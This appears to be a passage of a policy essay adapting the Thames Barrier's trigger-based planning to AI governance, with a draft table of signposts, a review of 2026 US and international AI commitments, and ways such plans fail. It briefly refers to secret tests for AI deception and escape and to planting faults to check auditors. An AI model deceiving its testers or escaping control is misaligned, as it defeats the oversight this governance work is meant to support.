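The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, from 2012, takes much the same approach to London's flood defenses. London depends on the Thames Barrier, a row of movable steel gates that close against storm surges. The agency compared several options, from improving the existing defenses to building a new barrier downstream, and worked out how much extra water each could handle, but it didn't commit to a replacement. It planned for water levels to rise about 90 centimeters by 2100 and checked that the options could cope with a rise of up to 2.7 meters.

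Staff watch ten indicators, including the sea level, the condition of the defenses and how often the barrier closes. In the winter of 2013–14 it closed 50 times, which the agency thinks is about the most it can reliably do in a year. After a ten-year review, the agency moved the date for raising the defenses upriver from 2065 to 2050, and it now intends to decide on the barrier's future by 2040.

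It has to decide so early because a new barrier takes decades to plan and build. The general rule is

trigger = limit − (speed of change × time needed to act)

If a barrier could handle 90 centimeters of sea-level rise and took 30 years to replace, work on the replacement would have to start at 60 centimeters if the sea rose one centimeter a year, and at 30 if it rose two.

AI is a much harder case than sea-level rise, which is slow and which anyone can track with a tide gauge. AI companies and rival governments change their behavior in response to being measured, and people dispute most of the measurements.

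### A draft pathway for AI

A pathway for AI could start with a few licensed companies and the measures above, provided the law already lets the government shift toward either more centralized or more distributed development. The thresholds in this draft are invented, and a real plan would need experts and opponents to debate each one.

| Signpost | Measurement | Trigger | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
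| The leader's margin | Months by which one American developer's best model, released or not, is ahead of the next developer's | More than six months, two quarters in a row | The leader accepts outside oversight and sells cheap access to models nearly as good as its best | The licensing agency |
| Evidence on alignment | Secret, frequently changed tests for deception and escape, plus confirmed incidents | Models from two developers fail in the same serious way | All licensed developers stop training more capable models until testers accept a fix; after six months without one, Congress votes on a single project | An expert board orders the stop |
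| A rival's mobilization | Share of the rival's advanced chips under one state program | More than half, according to intelligence agencies | Offer mutual inspection and a joint limit; consider a merger only if talks fail | The president, with a vote in Congress before any merger |
| Independence of auditors | Share of deliberately planted faults that auditors report, and share of their income from the company they audit | Below 70%, or above 10% | The government assigns auditors by lot and pays them from a levy on developers | The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress |
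| Pace of progress | Yearly gain of the best models on secret tests | Less than a quarter of the 2026 rate for two years | Let more developers train models without a license | The licensing agency, unless the expert board objects |

The licensing agency would need access to unreleased models to measure how far ahead the leading company is. The action aims to stop any one company from getting too far ahead, without requiring mergers. Forethought thinks oversight and rules on sharing access could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely, though the leader would still be hugely powerful.

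The alignment trigger requires failures at two developers because one might simply have been careless. Similar failures at both developers suggest a flaw in their shared methods. A merger wouldn't remove that flaw, so the developers stop first and the vote on a single project comes later. If a rival mobilizes, the response starts with talks because an immediate merger could confirm the rival's fears. The intelligence on a mobilization would be secret, and officials who already want a merger might exaggerate it, so they should at least have to show it to members of both parties in Congress.

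The last signpost is there because the others mostly lead to more control. Without a trigger for loosening controls, a plan would tighten them a little after each scare and never relax them.

Under the Thames rule, a government that waits for its rival to catch up can start too late. Suppose it wants to finish a merger before the American lead over China falls to three months, the lead is shrinking by half a month every month, and a merger takes eight months. It would have to start when the lead was 3 + 0.5 × 8 = 7 months. Epoch AI reports an average lag of seven months, so this government would have to begin now or find a faster option.

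Officials also have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they change policy. Merging companies carries a 10-point penalty in the worked example, so a government that already has Open competition should attempt it only if the probability of accidents is above 52%, compared with 41% for a government choosing afresh. A government that already has a Single project should try to dissolve it only if the probability is below 30%. Between 30% and 52%, a government should keep the policy it has, which also stops it from merging and splitting companies every time the evidence changes slightly.

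Evidence changes a probability according to how much more likely the evidence is if racing is the main danger than if it isn't. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the odds are p/(1 − p). Someone who starts at 25% would need a ratio of about 3.2 to pass 52%, and someone who starts at 10% would need 9.7. A single accident might have a ratio of only 1.5, because a careless company could have caused it anyway. Three independent accidents would multiply to 3.4, enough for the first person and far too little for the second. If both write their ratios down before anything happens, neither can easily reinterpret an accident afterward to suit a favorite policy.

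### The commitments of 2026

President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to set up internal controls on its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check the controls, have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess them, and have an independent board committee oversee everything and make sure problems get fixed. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it may eventually make sense to make the measures law.

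The Accord had no dates until December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those the companies have now accepted. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The deadline for the board committees is less firm. The White House said each company "will aim" to have its committee meet by the end of January, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The dates do not include a deadline for the auditors to finish.

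These are deadlines for setting up institutions, and an adaptive plan also needs triggers. Suppose an auditor finds that a company can't contain its newest model. Under the Accord, the company fixes the problem while its own board monitors the work. Nobody has agreed how bad a finding must be to stop training, and no outsider can order a stop.

The government also has its own measurements. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that a June executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. It also told them to design a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The order gave no role to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was already testing models. Officials finished the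 framework on schedule by August 1, but the White House wouldn't comment on whether it would be made public, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, then published a coalition letter asking the president to release the framework. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because companies could otherwise train their models to pass. The government could still publish the score that would trigger action and what that action would be.

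Two international commitments add channels for sharing information. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Axios reported in September that the United States and China have their own dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*).

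| Commitment | Measurement | Trigger | Action agreed in advance | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Company controls, which an auditor hired by the company assesses | None | The company fixes the problems it finds | Each company and its board |
| June executive order | Classified tests of hacking ability | None published | Early access for the government, if the developer agrees | Three agencies run the tests; developers control release |
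| Paris Call | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | None | None | Each signer |
| US–China dialogue | Reports through the incident channel | None announced | Talks | The two governments |

The commitments provide audits, some testing and early incident sharing, but almost nothing that would help a government decide when to change the number of developers. The US–China channel comes closest to supplying the rival-mobilization signpost. Either government could use it to offer mutual inspection, but it doesn't let them count each other's chips.

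Supporters of self-regulation have a reasonable case for starting this way. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework a positive step in many ways but notes that other questions remain unanswered. Companies can also change a voluntary standard faster than Congress can change a law. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Congress is at an impasse and that House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks AI progress has helped make the solutions in an earlier House report obsolete.

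However, the Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding," and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race dynamics can reduce the danger. His objection is especially strong for triggers, because a company that stops training when one fires loses ground to rivals that carry on. A voluntary trigger is therefore most likely to fail when the race is closest.

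The administration could still add triggers soon. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the administration's AI task force, led by the director of national intelligence, adopted its charter on October 15 and commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. The 120-day period ends on February 12, 2027, twelve days after the companies' internal standards are due. The task force could compare the six companies' standards, identify the strictest workable thresholds and ask all six to adopt them.

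### How adaptive plans fail

People can see a trigger and still ignore it. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in, and that executives pressed for faster testing. An ignored trigger leaves a gap between the date of a warning and any recorded decision about it. A plan can make triggers harder to ignore by having the agreed action take effect automatically unless the person in charge publishes a reason to cancel it.

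Companies can also satisfy a measure without serving its purpose. Desai points out that the Accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls, give it a narrow scope and still meet the December deadline as fully as a company that opened all its records. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a working auditor argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Like Desai, this auditor has a commercial interest in the outcome, but auditors do have an incentive to be lenient when companies can choose who audits them. Typical signs of gaming are training runs that cluster just below a reporting threshold and scores that rise on familiar tests but not on secret ones.

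Capture is harder to see, because overseers who have come to favor the companies still hold meetings and write reports. The June order set a 30-day period for voluntary review, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling this the industry's "latest victory." The task force is also supposed to prevent "overregulation," according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Neither fact proves capture, since slow reviews have real drawbacks that a regulator should consider. A better test is to plant faults in models and see whether auditors report them. An auditor who normally reports 80% of planted faults has about a one in 3,000 chance of missing five out of five, so a run of clean reports on these models would be strong evidence that something was wrong.

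Finally, events can outrun the reviews. Seven weeks into the task force's 120 days, its members were already discussing the cryptographic weaknesses that AI companies had found. If a signpost can change at any time and officials check it at fixed intervals,

average delay = half the interval between reviews + time needed to act

With annual reviews and six months to act, the average delay is 12 months, longer than the seven-month American lead. Quarterly reviews reduce it only to 7.5 months. If the law and the staff are ready beforehand, so that acting takes one month, quarterly reviews reduce it to 2.5 months. A government with limited time should therefore spend more of it on preparing the actions than on extra reviews, and should meet immediately after a serious incident.
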